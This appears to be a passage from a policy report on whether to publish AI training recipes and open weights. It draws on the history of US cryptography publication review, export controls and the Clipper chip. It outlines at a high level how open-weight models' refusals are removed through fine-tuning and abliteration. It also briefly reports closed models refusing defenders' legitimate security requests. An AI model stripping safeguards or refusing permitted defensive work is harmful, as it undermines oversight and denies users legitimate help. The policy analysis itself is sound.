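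Published training methods played a part here. Many of the variants use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers developed for language models and published in 2021. LoRA trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone, so adapting a model takes less computing power and produces a file that people can easily share. Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to remove Llama 2's refusals, but it is a general technique with a vast number of legitimate users. Reviewers who checked only for dangerous instructions would probably have approved the LoRA paper.

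### Use by defenders

In July 2026, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate the intrusion by OpenAI's models, after closed models refused its security requests. Investigators have to show a model malicious code and ask what it does, so a safeguard may not be able to tell them from attackers. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an opinion piece published by deeplearning.ai, presents the episode as clear proof that open models make defence easier. It also accuses closed-model companies of lobbying against their open competitors.

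One episode can't establish the general claim, but it complicates the test results. CAISI recorded GLM-5.2's compliance with requests to build exploits as a gap in its safeguards, but similar compliance made the model useful to Hugging Face. Any safeguard that can't verify who is asking will have this problem. A closed-model company could address it by giving vetted defenders fewer restrictions, if it can vet them before an emergency.

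Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before malicious users had anything comparable. Open models then let everyone else do similar work. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 rated medium or high in severity and some that were about 40 years old (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026).

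Large totals need checking, however. An article from the Italian company noze, also titled *GLM-5.3*, notes that in the research behind the CyberGym test, manual review of 759 program crashes confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws. Maintainers then have to write a repair and persuade users to install it. jyn considers this last stage the hard part of the remaining work.

Attackers can study a patch to learn what flaw it fixes. In one of Anthropic's examples, an exploit for a publicly known flaw cost $20.40 to produce. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, Saxe argues that AI has so far favoured defenders, partly because they can use it to fix flaws on a large scale. Whether that continues will depend on how quickly ordinary organisations install the patches.

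### Marginal risk

These records describe harm from models that people can already get. To decide about another release, a developer needs to know its marginal risk, which OpenAI considered before it released gpt-oss. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The marginal risk is the difference

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

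If an open model explains a technique that people can also find with a search engine, the model's marginal harm is less than the total harm people do with that technique.

Kapoor and colleagues ask an assessor to identify a specific threat, then describe the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The assessor next looks for evidence that open models add to the risk and considers how easily people could defend against this added, or marginal, risk, stating the assumptions throughout. When they applied this framework to existing research in early 2024, they found too little evidence to measure the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. They judged it low at the time for automated discovery of software flaws, but considerable for sexual images made without consent, which they found difficult to defend against.

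The judgement about images still holds, but the one about software needs revising because GLM-5.3 can do things that no open model could do in 2024. It was also clearly more capable than the models people could download just before its release. In Anthropic's test on other software, GLM-5.3 took full control in 4% of attempts, while GLM-5.2 never did. How much harm followed is much less certain, as the disagreement between Lambert's findings and Anthropic's warning shows.

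How much a published recipe adds also depends on the user. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, in the newsletter mtslive, argues that an amateur gains much more from Mythos than from GLM-5.2, but that the difference is much smaller for a state that can employ hundreds of experts. By the same reasoning, an open model's refusals matter most for amateur users, who are also the most likely to rely on an altered copy that someone else made.

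The baseline for measuring marginal risk changes as models are released. Now that anyone can download GLM-5.3, releasing a second model of equal ability adds little risk, even if both are dangerous. The second developer can therefore truthfully report a low marginal risk because another company has already increased the risk.

### When publication helps attackers or defenders more

Marginal risk is a way to measure the result of publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) tried to explain what determines it in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Publishing a result helps people who would misuse it and people who would protect against the misuse, and their paper names five factors that decide which effect is larger:

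- whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, from their own work or another source
- how well attackers and defenders can each understand the knowledge and put it to use
- how many more people would work on a defence after publication
- whether an effective defence exists to be found
- how difficult or expensive it is to get that defence to everyone who needs it

Computer security scores well on most of these. Criminals may already know about a flaw, outside experts can help fix it, and a software company can send the fix to millions of machines. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that their field was similar. Many misuses of AI exploit features of society, such as people's trust in photographs, that no one can fix quickly.

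The software flaws GLM-5.3 finds can be fixed, so releasing the model helps defenders, though the benefit is limited by the speed of repair. Its refusals can be removed, and this can't be fixed in copies people already have. The balance of benefit and harm is worse for fake nudes, because a woman whose face someone has put into a sexual image can't install anything that stops the next one, and detection tools mainly help websites remove images after the harm has begun.

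The length of the defenders' head start also matters. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to act before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. If the gap is about four months, an organisation that takes six months to update its software benefits little from it.

### Three releases compared

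A developer could publish a paper on its principles, a full recipe without weights, or the weights of a model trained to refuse certain requests. This comparison of the three options assumes that similar open models already exist.

| | Paper on principles | Full recipe without weights | Weights with trained refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What attackers gain | Almost nothing | Possibly a way to strengthen a model they already have | A model they can run in private, with refusals they can remove |
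| What they still need | A whole training process | A base model, computing power and skill | Suitable computers, or someone else's altered copy |
| What defenders gain | A standard for judging a model's conduct | A method they can test, improve and adopt | A model for private security work and research |
| Can corrections reach users? | Yes, in a new edition | Yes, if other developers retrain their models | Not in copies that users choose to keep |

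Publishing the paper on principles is easy to justify. A statement that a model should refuse to help with weapons gives an attacker no information about how to build a weapon or stop the refusal. The paper's benefit is also modest, but that is enough to justify publication when the marginal risk is close to zero.

A full recipe needs more care because its parts differ in whom they help. Example refusals and preference pairs mainly help someone who wants a model to behave well. An attacker could reverse the pairs so that training favours the harmful answer, but a large published collection gives little help because removing refusals is already easy. Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in 2023, and abliteration requires no harmful answers.

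Z.ai used training tasks with automatic rewards to make GLM-5.3 much better at exploiting software. ChinaTalk's interview with Saxe discusses how states might post-train open models such as GLM and Kimi into cyber weapons. To do this, they could use published environments for training models to find and exploit flaws, along with working code and settings that someone else has paid to discover. States with strong AI researchers could build much of this themselves, so a less capable state or a well-funded criminal group would gain more from the published material. Most ordinary criminals could not run a large training process even with full instructions, which is why Shevlane and Dafoe's question about who can absorb the knowledge matters here.

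Releasing the weights helps attackers most, because the developer has already done the training and attackers don't need to understand it. The model's refusals still stop people who ask a direct question and go no further, and a business that hosts the model will usually want to keep them. But they are weak protection against a determined user, since Anthropic's team removed them on its first attempt.

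### Isolating the recipe's contribution

Many releases, including Apertus and Olmo, combine a recipe with weights, so harm that follows a release may not be due to the recipe. Judging how much the recipe contributed requires comparing the release with an otherwise identical one that keeps the recipe private.

Write H(w, r) for the expected number of serious incidents in a year. Let w be 1 if the developer releases the weights and 0 if it doesn't, and let r do the same for the recipe. When the weights are public, the recipe's own contribution is

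H(1, 1) − H(1, 0)

and when they are not, it is H(0, 1) − H(0, 0). The difference H(1, 1) − H(0, 0) measures the whole package.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose existing tools would lead to 40 serious incidents in a year. Publishing the recipe adds one, because somebody uses its training code to improve an already available model. Releasing the weights attracts 1,000 people who want to misuse the new model. Of those who remove its refusals, 2% cause an incident they could not have caused otherwise.

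Suppose that refusals are as weak as today's, and that 900 of the 1,000 people remove them without the recipe and 920 with it. The weights then add 900 × 0.02 = 18 incidents if the recipe is secret, and 18.4 if it is public. Now suppose that the developer has a stronger safeguard that works mainly because attackers don't know how it was made, and that 100 people remove it without the recipe and 400 with it.

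| Invented case | Incidents, recipe secret | Incidents, recipe public | Recipe's own contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights released | 40 | 41 | 1 |
| Weights with easily removed refusals | 58 | 59.4 | 1.4 |
| Weights with a safeguard that depends on secrecy | 42 | 49 | 7 |

In the middle row, the recipe caused 1.4 extra incidents, but someone who blamed it for the whole package would count 19.4. The last row is the best argument for withholding a recipe. It has fewer incidents in total, but much of the protection disappears once people learn the method. By Kerckhoffs's standard that safeguard is badly designed, since a leak would have the same effect as publication. A developer might still prefer it to refusals that nearly anyone can remove.

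The calculation should also include benefits. If other companies copy the published refusals into their hosted models and this prevents three incidents a year, the recipe's net effect on annual incidents becomes −2 in the first row, −1.6 in the second and +4 in the third. The evidence that developers adopt safeguards they gain little from is weak, so the recipe might prevent fewer than three. With no adoption, it does slight harm in every row.

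Current open-weight models seem closest to the middle row. Anthropic's researchers edited away GLM-5.3's refusals without needing an alignment recipe from Z.ai, and so did the hobbyists who published their own versions. The example's estimate of one extra incident from improving existing models is less certain. That number may be too high for a recipe that consists of a charter, refusals and preference data, but it could be far too low for one that includes thousands of exercises in attacking software.

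Researchers could measure part of what a published recipe adds to misuse. They could give two equally skilled teams the same weights, give only one team the recipe, and compare how much time and money each spends to remove the refusals while keeping the model's abilities. A second experiment could start from an older open model and test how much training with the recipe improves the model's skill at attacks. Apertus and Olmo 3 would suit the first experiment because their recipes are already public, so using them would add little risk. Because Z.ai has kept GLM-5.3's training tasks private, it would have to run the second experiment with them itself or share them with a testing body such as CAISI.

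## Review of research papers before publication

A developer that can't tell whether its recipe would help attackers could show it to someone better informed before publishing it. Between 1975 and 1982, the US government tried to arrange this for cryptography papers through *prepublication review*, where an authority reads a paper before it appears and can ask for changes. An alignment training recipe is more like a cryptography paper than an encryption product, because both the recipe and the paper describe a method that readers must turn into a working system themselves.

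### A warning about arms exports

The dispute began over research funding. In June 1975 a researcher told the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of basic research at American universities, that only the NSA could legally fund work on cryptography. The foundation's lawyers found no such law. The House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), recounts that two NSA officials visited the foundation in April 1977 and suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control of the field. When told that no such directive covered research, they said they would have to get a law passed. The foundation agreed to send the NSA cryptography proposals for comment but would not accept secret advice against funding one.

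That July, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium with more work from his group. Meyer warned that the institute and its authors might be breaking the arms export rules, which covered cryptography. He gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had written on his own initiative.

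Hellman had asked NSA staff which subjects to avoid so that he could stay clear of the agency's secrets, but they would not tell him. He then asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he could go on publishing. According to Corrigan-Gibbs's (2014) article in Stanford's alumni magazine, Schwartz concluded that publishing did not in itself break federal law. The rules on classified information did not seem to cover unclassified research. To use the arms export law, prosecutors would have to treat a talk as an export and then overcome the constitutional protection of free speech. Schwartz added that Stanford would defend Hellman but could not pay a fine or go to jail for him.

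Three days before the symposium, Schwartz advised two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, not to present their papers, because the university might struggle to justify paying students' legal bills. On 10 October, Hellman gave their talks while they stood on the stage. At MIT, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had just devised RSA, the first workable public-key cipher. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* reports that Rivest stopped mailing copies of their paper on the advice of their own lawyers. The three then decided to present the work and resume the mailing. The government took no action against anyone.

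In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that the export rules were unconstitutional where they stopped private scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. They thought a review requirement might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and fair procedures. Neither the department nor the White House published this opinion, so for almost two years researchers did not know that the government's lawyers largely agreed with Schwartz.

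### Secrecy orders on two inventions

The government had stronger powers over patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must forbid an inventor to disclose an invention if the head of a defence agency believes that disclosure would harm national security. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, one of its professors. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him not to discuss it with anyone except federal agents, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that the office did not tell Davida why it had issued the order, when the order would end or how to appeal. A group in Seattle led by Carl Nicolai received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler.

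Both cases caused a public outcry. The government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's that October. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director since the summer of 1977, called the first order a bureaucratic error. Middle managers had requested it even though the material had already appeared in print. Inman had personally approved the second. His senior reviewers disagreed about whether the scrambler needed secrecy, and he thought the agency should favour security when unsure. Officials responsible only for security have a strong incentive to decide doubtful cases that way.

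The law affected only people who wanted a patent. Davida could have sent the same idea to a journal without asking anyone.

### Inman's letters about research grants

In July and August 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about research proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The NSA had decided that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and it offered to discuss NSA funding for the work. The NSF told Adleman that it would fund only the parts that did not interest the NSA. Adleman did not want the NSA's money because he worried that the agency might classify his work and cut off his funds if he objected.

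After the *New York Times* put the story on its front page, the foundation funded Adleman that December. The grant required him to report any result that might need classification and to delay publishing it for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant, which it considered unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. Rivest received his grant in September 1981, after MIT and the foundation agreed on different wording.

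Another weakness of reviewing proposals is that nobody knows the results yet. The NSA had earlier approved the grant that Rivest used to develop RSA. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, Rivest's proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

### How the voluntary review worked

Inman had meanwhile asked for talks with universities. The American Council on Education, an association of colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which first met in March 1980. It had eight members from universities and professional societies, plus the NSA's general counsel. None of the eight sought a security clearance, so they could not examine the evidence for the agency's fears. They still voted seven to one to consider restraints on publication, assuming for the sake of argument that some papers could endanger national security.

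The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy the country needed and partly because researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme. In January 1981 it recommended a two-year trial, which worked as follows:

1. The NSA consulted the professional societies and announced which subjects it wanted to see.
2. An author who chose to take part sent the manuscript to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
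3. NSA staff read it promptly. They could ask the author to change or delete passages or to delay publication, and had to explain why as far as secrecy allowed.
4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five people with security clearances. The NSA's director appointed two of them and the President's science adviser appointed three. The NSA did not have to follow the committee's advice.
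5. The author and the journal could still refuse and publish the paper unchanged.

Davida cast the only vote against the plan and wrote a minority report. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems, and that a voluntary scheme could be the first step to a compulsory one. He also doubted that the NSA's attempt to control publication was legal, and expected research to suffer if authors withheld results. He wrote that the agency should instead "stay ahead of others".

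Wallerstein counted about 46 papers that went through the process by 1982. The NSA raised security concerns about two, and both cases ended in an agreement that satisfied everyone. Landau counted 35 papers and reported that the NSA suggested "minor changes" to two. The sources don't explain the difference, but on either count the agency objected to about one paper in 20. It may have objected to a larger share of the papers it never received, since researchers who expected objections had a reason not to submit their work.

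Professional societies gave limited support to the NSA's review of papers before publication. The Association for Computing Machinery encouraged authors to send their papers to the agency but didn't check whether they did. The American Mathematical Society passed on the agency's requests without endorsing them.

### Inman's argument and the replies

Inman argued that authors, however responsible, cannot judge the danger of their own papers, so someone who knows the secrets has to review the papers before publication. Suppose a mathematician publishes a way to break a type of cipher machine. A foreign ministry that uses the machine reads the paper and buys a better one, and the NSA loses a source of intelligence. The mathematician could not have known about that source, and the NSA could not have warned the mathematician without revealing it.

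Researchers might also independently publish a principle that the US government's own cipher machines relied on. Some of those machines dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing others to last until 2030, so it could not replace them all quickly.

In a January 1979 speech, Inman said that any legal restriction should cover only "a central core of critical cryptologic information". He also said that the government should have to prove the need for it, a court should review the decision, and anyone who lost money should receive compensation. The following year he told Congress that policing ideas would be extraordinarily difficult and that no scheme would work unless researchers agreed to it.

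He was right that authors lacked information they would need. IBM's designers had known about differential cryptanalysis since 1974, and an outsider who discovered it in 1980 would not have known why the government wanted it kept quiet. But when only the agency can see a danger, it can exaggerate that danger without anyone noticing. Inman suggested that the House intelligence committee, which could see the classified evidence, should examine the claim and report its conclusions. That would have been better than asking eight academics to accept the claim without seeing the evidence.

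Critics also questioned how much secrecy could still achieve. The historian David Kahn wrote that most military and diplomatic networks already used ciphers that nobody could break in practice. If so, new papers would do little to help the best-protected governments. This argument is incomplete, because Inman said that the NSA still had some successes, presumably against less careful targets.

Walling, Parker and Wood (1981) argued in *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography* that banks, businesses and civilian agencies increasingly depended on computers, and that weak protection for these systems could itself endanger the country. Landau gives an example from 1972 and 1973, when the Soviet Union used information from intercepted Agriculture Department telephone calls to help it buy record amounts of American grain. Walling and colleagues advised the government not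 to use arms export rules against scientific talks and papers. Their study was unclassified and did not measure the damage to intelligence, so it could not weigh that damage against civilian needs.

Davida's point about basic and applied research counts against the idea of a small critical core. He told Congress that cheap microprocessors let people turn an abstract procedure into a working encryption machine almost overnight, but that speed also made papers more useful to foreign governments. The Commerce Department had concluded in 1980 that publication alone rarely transfers a technology, because recipients also need practical knowledge and contact with people who have it. This was probably true of most engineering but less so of ciphers.

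Inman later said that people had adopted the new ciphers much more slowly than he expected, so the loss to intelligence was smaller than he had feared. By 2014 he was worried about stolen designs for the F-35 fighter jet. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the same decision again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make strong protection available. This shows that he had given too little weight to the harm that weak civilian encryption could do, though his original fear may still have been reasonable, because slow adoption was partly luck.

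### Why authors took part and why the scheme faded

Nobody seems to have surveyed authors about why they took part, but the scheme required little of them. The NSA read each paper while the journal's referees were reading it, so authors usually lost no time. They could refuse without penalty, and the agency rarely asked for anything. Some researchers also wanted to avoid doing harm, as Hellman had when he asked which subjects to leave alone.

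Compulsory review might have been worse than voluntary review. The NSA told the study group that it was also considering a law to require review, and the legal position was still unsettled. But such a law was less likely than it seemed. The agency's internal history describes Inman's earlier proposal for legislation as "dead on arrival", because Congress and the Carter administration both wanted less military control over trade and research.

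The field was also unusually easy to organise. Wallerstein described a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewing agency employed experts in the subject. He doubted that the arrangement would transfer easily to sciences without these advantages.

Even so, the NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one that reported a radical breakthrough, would get past the review and do serious damage. Sending a manuscript to the journal and the agency at the same time made this more likely, because referees and colleagues might have copies before the NSA had finished reading. But an advisory panel to the NSF called the review "unnecessary, unprecedented" and likely to damage American research.

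The review lasted about a decade. Inman said it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987), an Office of Technology Assessment report for Congress, describes how banks were using information safeguards to reduce errors and fraud, and how businesses were developing common requirements through open standards bodies. As companies and more universities entered the field, the NSA could no longer rely on a small group of people who knew each other.

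The NSA could also influence cryptography without authors' voluntary cooperation. It secured a promise from the Office of Naval Research to coordinate grants with it. It had already shaped the key length of the Data Encryption Standard. The agency wanted 48 bits, IBM's design had 64, and they settled on 56.

### AI organisations that hold work back

In AI, the organisation that does the research usually decides what to withhold. The best-known early example is GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model but withheld the full weights, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far.

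In August 2019, before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own version of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had gained some months to study the risks, but others had learned from the paper and the publicity that the project was worth copying and roughly how to do it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, went further in November 2018, when it announced that it would keep most new research private unless it had a specific reason to publish. It feared that its ideas could speed up the development of dangerous systems, and it wanted its researchers to think without worrying about what was safe to release. Two years later it reported that the research had made limited progress. Outsiders could not tell whether the work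 contained anything dangerous, or whether criticism would have improved it.

Larger companies now routinely withhold training methods. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues note in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published work on capabilities, to avoid accelerating AI progress. The same year, OpenAI left the training method out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some of its generative AI papers. These companies still publish some alignment work, but they seldom include enough data and settings for others to repeat the training.

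The two reasons OpenAI gave are hard to separate, because hiding a method from reckless developers also hides it from competitors. Only the company knows which reason mattered more. The NSA had its own institutional interests, but it did not make money from the papers it asked authors to change.

When a company says it is withholding research for safety reasons, outsiders have to take that on trust, much as the 1980 study group took the NSA's fears on trust. A panel with access to the withheld work and no stake in the company could judge whether the secrecy was necessary.

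Wasil and colleagues propose that AI companies set up review boards with members from their safety and security teams. Researchers would answer a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing, and the company could store sensitive findings in a private, dated archive. The dates could later help researchers prove that they had found something first. The 1981 scheme offered no such help to authors who agreed to delay publication. The boards would be less independent than the 1981 appeal committee, where outsiders appointed most of the members.

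Voluntary restraint also works only if everyone with the same result withholds it, because one laboratory can make a method public even if nine others hold it back.

### What a review of alignment recipes would need

The 1981 scheme was not legally binding. We can use the four questions about enforceability to work out how a compulsory version might have worked and how a similar rule would work for training recipes.

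| Question | Cryptography papers in 1981 | Alignment training recipes now |
|---|---|---|
| Can the authority find the authors? | Yes, for most in the United States | Yes for companies and institutes, often not for hobbyists |
| Can the authors comply? | Yes, until copies circulate | Yes, until others download the files |
| Would anyone see a breach? | Yes, once the paper appeared | Yes for a public release, but not for private sharing |
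| Is a substitute available out of reach? | Sometimes, from researchers abroad | Yes, including complete recipes that are already public |

The last question is the hardest for recipes. An American reviewer could ask the Allen Institute to delay the next version of Olmo, but has no authority over Z.ai or the Swiss team behind Apertus. Review could still be worthwhile for material with no public equivalent, such as Z.ai's unpublished exercises in attacking software. Reviewing refusal examples would accomplish little, because people can already get them elsewhere and don't need them to remove a model's refusals.

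Reviewers would therefore need a short list of the material they want to see, much like Inman's central core. The list should include training tasks that build skill in cyberattacks, but not charters or ordinary preference data. It should also include detailed criteria for testing a model's knowledge of weapons, which the Apertus team withheld without being asked. With such a list, reviewers would not have to read every paper in a field that now has many thousands of researchers.

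Reviewers of training recipes would need to run experiments as well as read the papers. An NSA mathematician could read a cipher paper and compare it with what the agency already knew, but nobody can read the millions of examples in the Apertus fine-tuning mixture and predict what they will do to a model. A reviewer would have to train one model with the questionable part of the recipe and another without it, then test both for dangerous skills. This is practical for a short stage such as the Apertus charter training, but it would cost far more for a long run of reinforcement learning like Z.ai's.

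No organisation is in quite the position the NSA was. CAISI can test models for dangerous abilities, but AI companies know more about the newest training methods, and a company that reviewed a rival's recipe would learn its secrets. Independent reviewers would need to see the companies' unpublished work to know what is already possible, and they would need strict rules against sharing it. They should also have to consider the benefits of publishing. The NSA's reviewers had little reason to consider, for example, how a better cipher would help banks.

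Reviews would be harder to schedule than in 1981 because AI researchers usually post their papers online without waiting for a journal, so a review would add its own delay. The 60-day limit in Adleman's grant is a reasonable model because authors would know the longest possible delay in advance. A government could put the same condition in its own research grants, where it can find the authors and withhold money from anyone who ignores the rule. The condition would not cover companies that pay for their own research, including those with the most powerful training methods.

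## Export licences, key escrow and the courts in cryptography

The NSA could only ask to see researchers' papers, but the US government could control products by law. A company that wanted to sell encryption abroad needed an *export licence*, government permission to send a controlled item, or knowledge of it, to foreigners. From 1993, officials also promoted *key escrow*, in which someone keeps a copy of each encryption key so that the state can read messages.

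Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) says that the Clinton administration doubted it could change this, so it used export rules to influence what companies sold at home and abroad.

### Weak encryption abroad, strong encryption at home

Until 1996, export law treated most encryption as a weapon. A licence covered one product and one named customer, and getting it could take months. Officials could refuse it even if the customer could easily buy an equivalent from another country. Goods with both civilian and military uses, such as aircraft, came under looser rules that took foreign suppliers into account. Diffie and Landau explain that encryption was hard to classify because a bank that moves a billion dollars needs as strong a cipher as a general does, whereas a law can separate hunting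 rifles from artillery by size.

Officials used key length to decide which encryption products could be exported. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security agreed on quick approval for products that used two of the company's ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits. Officials usually refused stronger products, with exceptions for banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. In January 1997, a search through the possible keys found a 40-bit key in 3.5 hours. At that speed, a 56-bit key would have taken about 26 years, but in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke one with faster equipment that cost less than $250,000.

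The 40-bit limit was a compromise for the NSA too. An agency that intercepts huge numbers of messages has a fraction of a second to decide whether to record each one. Diffie and Landau point out that even weak encryption would interfere with this if widely used, because the agency would have to store messages before knowing whether they mattered.

Netscape, which made a leading web browser of the 1990s, complied by producing two versions. The US edition encrypted web traffic with 128-bit keys and the international edition with 40-bit keys. The RSA keys that protected the exchange of these keys also differed, typically having at least 1,024 bits in the US edition and 512 in the international one. RSA keys have to be longer because an attacker can break one by finding the two prime numbers multiplied to make the public key, without trying every possible key.

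Getting the US edition was so much trouble that most people, even in the United States, ended up with the international one. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes how Microsoft, Apple and Lotus also weakened or removed the encryption in their foreign versions. Many companies could not afford to make two versions, so they sold the weak one everywhere. A stronger domestic version would also have shown foreign customers that theirs was weaker, and a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. The export rules thus limited encryption within the United States, even though no law there prohibited using it.

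### PGP, printed source code and foreign products

Individuals were harder to control than companies. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that encrypted email and files with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. It appeared only on American websites, but foreigners could download it. The government regarded posting encryption software online as exporting it, and US Customs opened an investigation in 1993. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason.

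Diffie and Landau suspect that MIT Press contributed to this by publishing PGP's complete source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read. The government claimed control over electronic source code but not over printed code, where the constitutional protection of free speech was clearest. In March 1998 Network Associates, which had bought Zimmermann's company, announced that a Swiss firm had written its own version of PGP from a printed book. Network Associates believed that nobody had broken the law, because it had given the firm no technical help. A Dutch company then sold the Swiss product under the PGP name.

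A determined person could therefore get strong encryption almost anywhere, but most people did not bother. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed people from both sides of the dispute, several of whom remembered PGP as far too hard for ordinary users. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, told them that the agency worried much more about large companies and assumed that small developers would make mistakes it could exploit. On that account, the main target of the export rules was encryption that millions of people would use without thinking about it, so PGP did not defeat them.

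Companies collected evidence that foreign competitors would supply encryption products if Americans could not. A trade group, the Software Publishers Association, found 143 foreign products in 1993, compared with 133 American ones. In 1997 the security company Trusted Information Systems counted 656 foreign products from 29 countries. Two years later, George Washington University found more than 800 from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption.

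Schneier (1999) writes in *International Cryptography* that officials first said foreign products did not exist and then, after the surveys, said they were no good. The Congressional Research Service records a more careful version of the second claim: few people used the foreign products, and some were weaker than advertised. The surveys could not settle this because they counted products, not users. They did show that a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group could buy a substitute.

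### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a device that would encrypt phone calls with the Data Encryption Standard. It was the first such product from a company with the marketing strength to sell it widely. The National Research Council describes the government's response as partly an effort to prevent a mass market for devices that would obstruct lawful wiretaps. In April 1993, the White House announced the Clipper chip, which manufacturers could put in telephones. It worked as follows:

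1. Each chip contained Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key, and its own permanent key, U.
2. The government split U into two parts so that U = U₁ ⊕ U₂, the same mixing operation as in the Data Encryption Standard. NIST kept one part and the Treasury Department kept the other. Neither part alone revealed anything about U.
3. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a new key, K, and encrypted the conversation with it.
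4. The sending chip also transmitted a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained K in a form that only someone with U could recover, a number identifying the chip, and a 16-bit checksum.
5. The receiving chip tested the checksum and refused to decrypt the call if the test failed.
6. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could identify the chip from the block, get U₁ and U₂ from the two agencies, combine them to recover K, and listen to the call.

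Officials hoped the strength of the Skipjack cipher would win people over. They let a panel of outside experts study it, and the panel found no significant risk that anyone could break the cipher through a shortcut.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, found a flaw in the key escrow system of the US government's Clipper chip. Each call carried a block of data that police could use to recover the encryption key, and the receiving telephone checked the block using a 16-bit checksum. Such a checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try made-up blocks until one passed. The receiving telephone would then accept the call, but the block would be useless to the police. The flaw did not make conversations less private, but it let criminals use the government's own strong cipher without escrow.

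Use of the Clipper chip was voluntary, and the government relied on its own purchases to create a market. AT&T put the chip in its telephone device, but the Justice Department was the only significant buyer. When NIST asked for public comments in 1993, only two of the 320 it received were favourable. In a March 1994 poll, 80% of Americans opposed the chip. The project had ended by 1996.

### From escrow to "key recovery"

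After Clipper, the administration offered companies looser export rules if they built escrow into their software. It no longer insisted on a secret cipher or on government agencies holding the keys. In 1996 it renamed the scheme "key recovery", which emphasised that customers could recover their data if they lost a key. Companies wanted this for stored files, but had much less use for a spare key to a phone call, which nobody needs to decrypt again after it ends.

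Under rules issued in December 1996, a company could export products with 56-bit keys for two years if it promised to develop key recovery. Officials checked its progress every six months and could refuse to renew its licence. Products that already had key recovery could be exported with keys of any length. Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and RSA, formed a Key Recovery Alliance, which grew to more than 50 members. Their commitment is hard to judge, because RSA's chief executive, Jim Bidzos, publicly attacked the government's plans less than a year after his company joined.

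In September 1997 FBI director Louis Freeh went further and told the Senate that all encryption products made in or imported into the United States should include key recovery. The House Intelligence Committee approved an amendment with a similar requirement, but Congress never passed it. In September 1998 the administration stopped requiring recovery plans for exports of 56-bit products.

### Why key escrow ended

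Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" for the Clipper chip. But the discovery cannot explain the end of key escrow more generally, since the government pursued the policy for several more years. Jarvis and Martin asked 55 people connected with the policy for interviews and spoke to 11 of them in 2021. None named the flaw Blaze found as the deciding reason. Most thought the main cause was industry's warning that foreigners would not buy products the US government could read. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired President Clinton's committee on encryption, remembered industry as the strongest voice.

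Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed and thought the main driver was a series of court rulings against the export rules, combined with public anger over privacy. His view has some support from a formerly secret government paper, quoted in beSpacific's *The Evolution of US Government Restrictions on Using and Exporting Encryption Technologies*, in which Michael Schwartzbeck wrote that academic, commercial and free speech advocates had "seriously jeopardized" the government's legal right to control encryption. McConnell, however, said that the court cases never came up as an important consideration in the policy documents his committee sent to the president. Government lawyers may well have worried about cases that the White House ignored.

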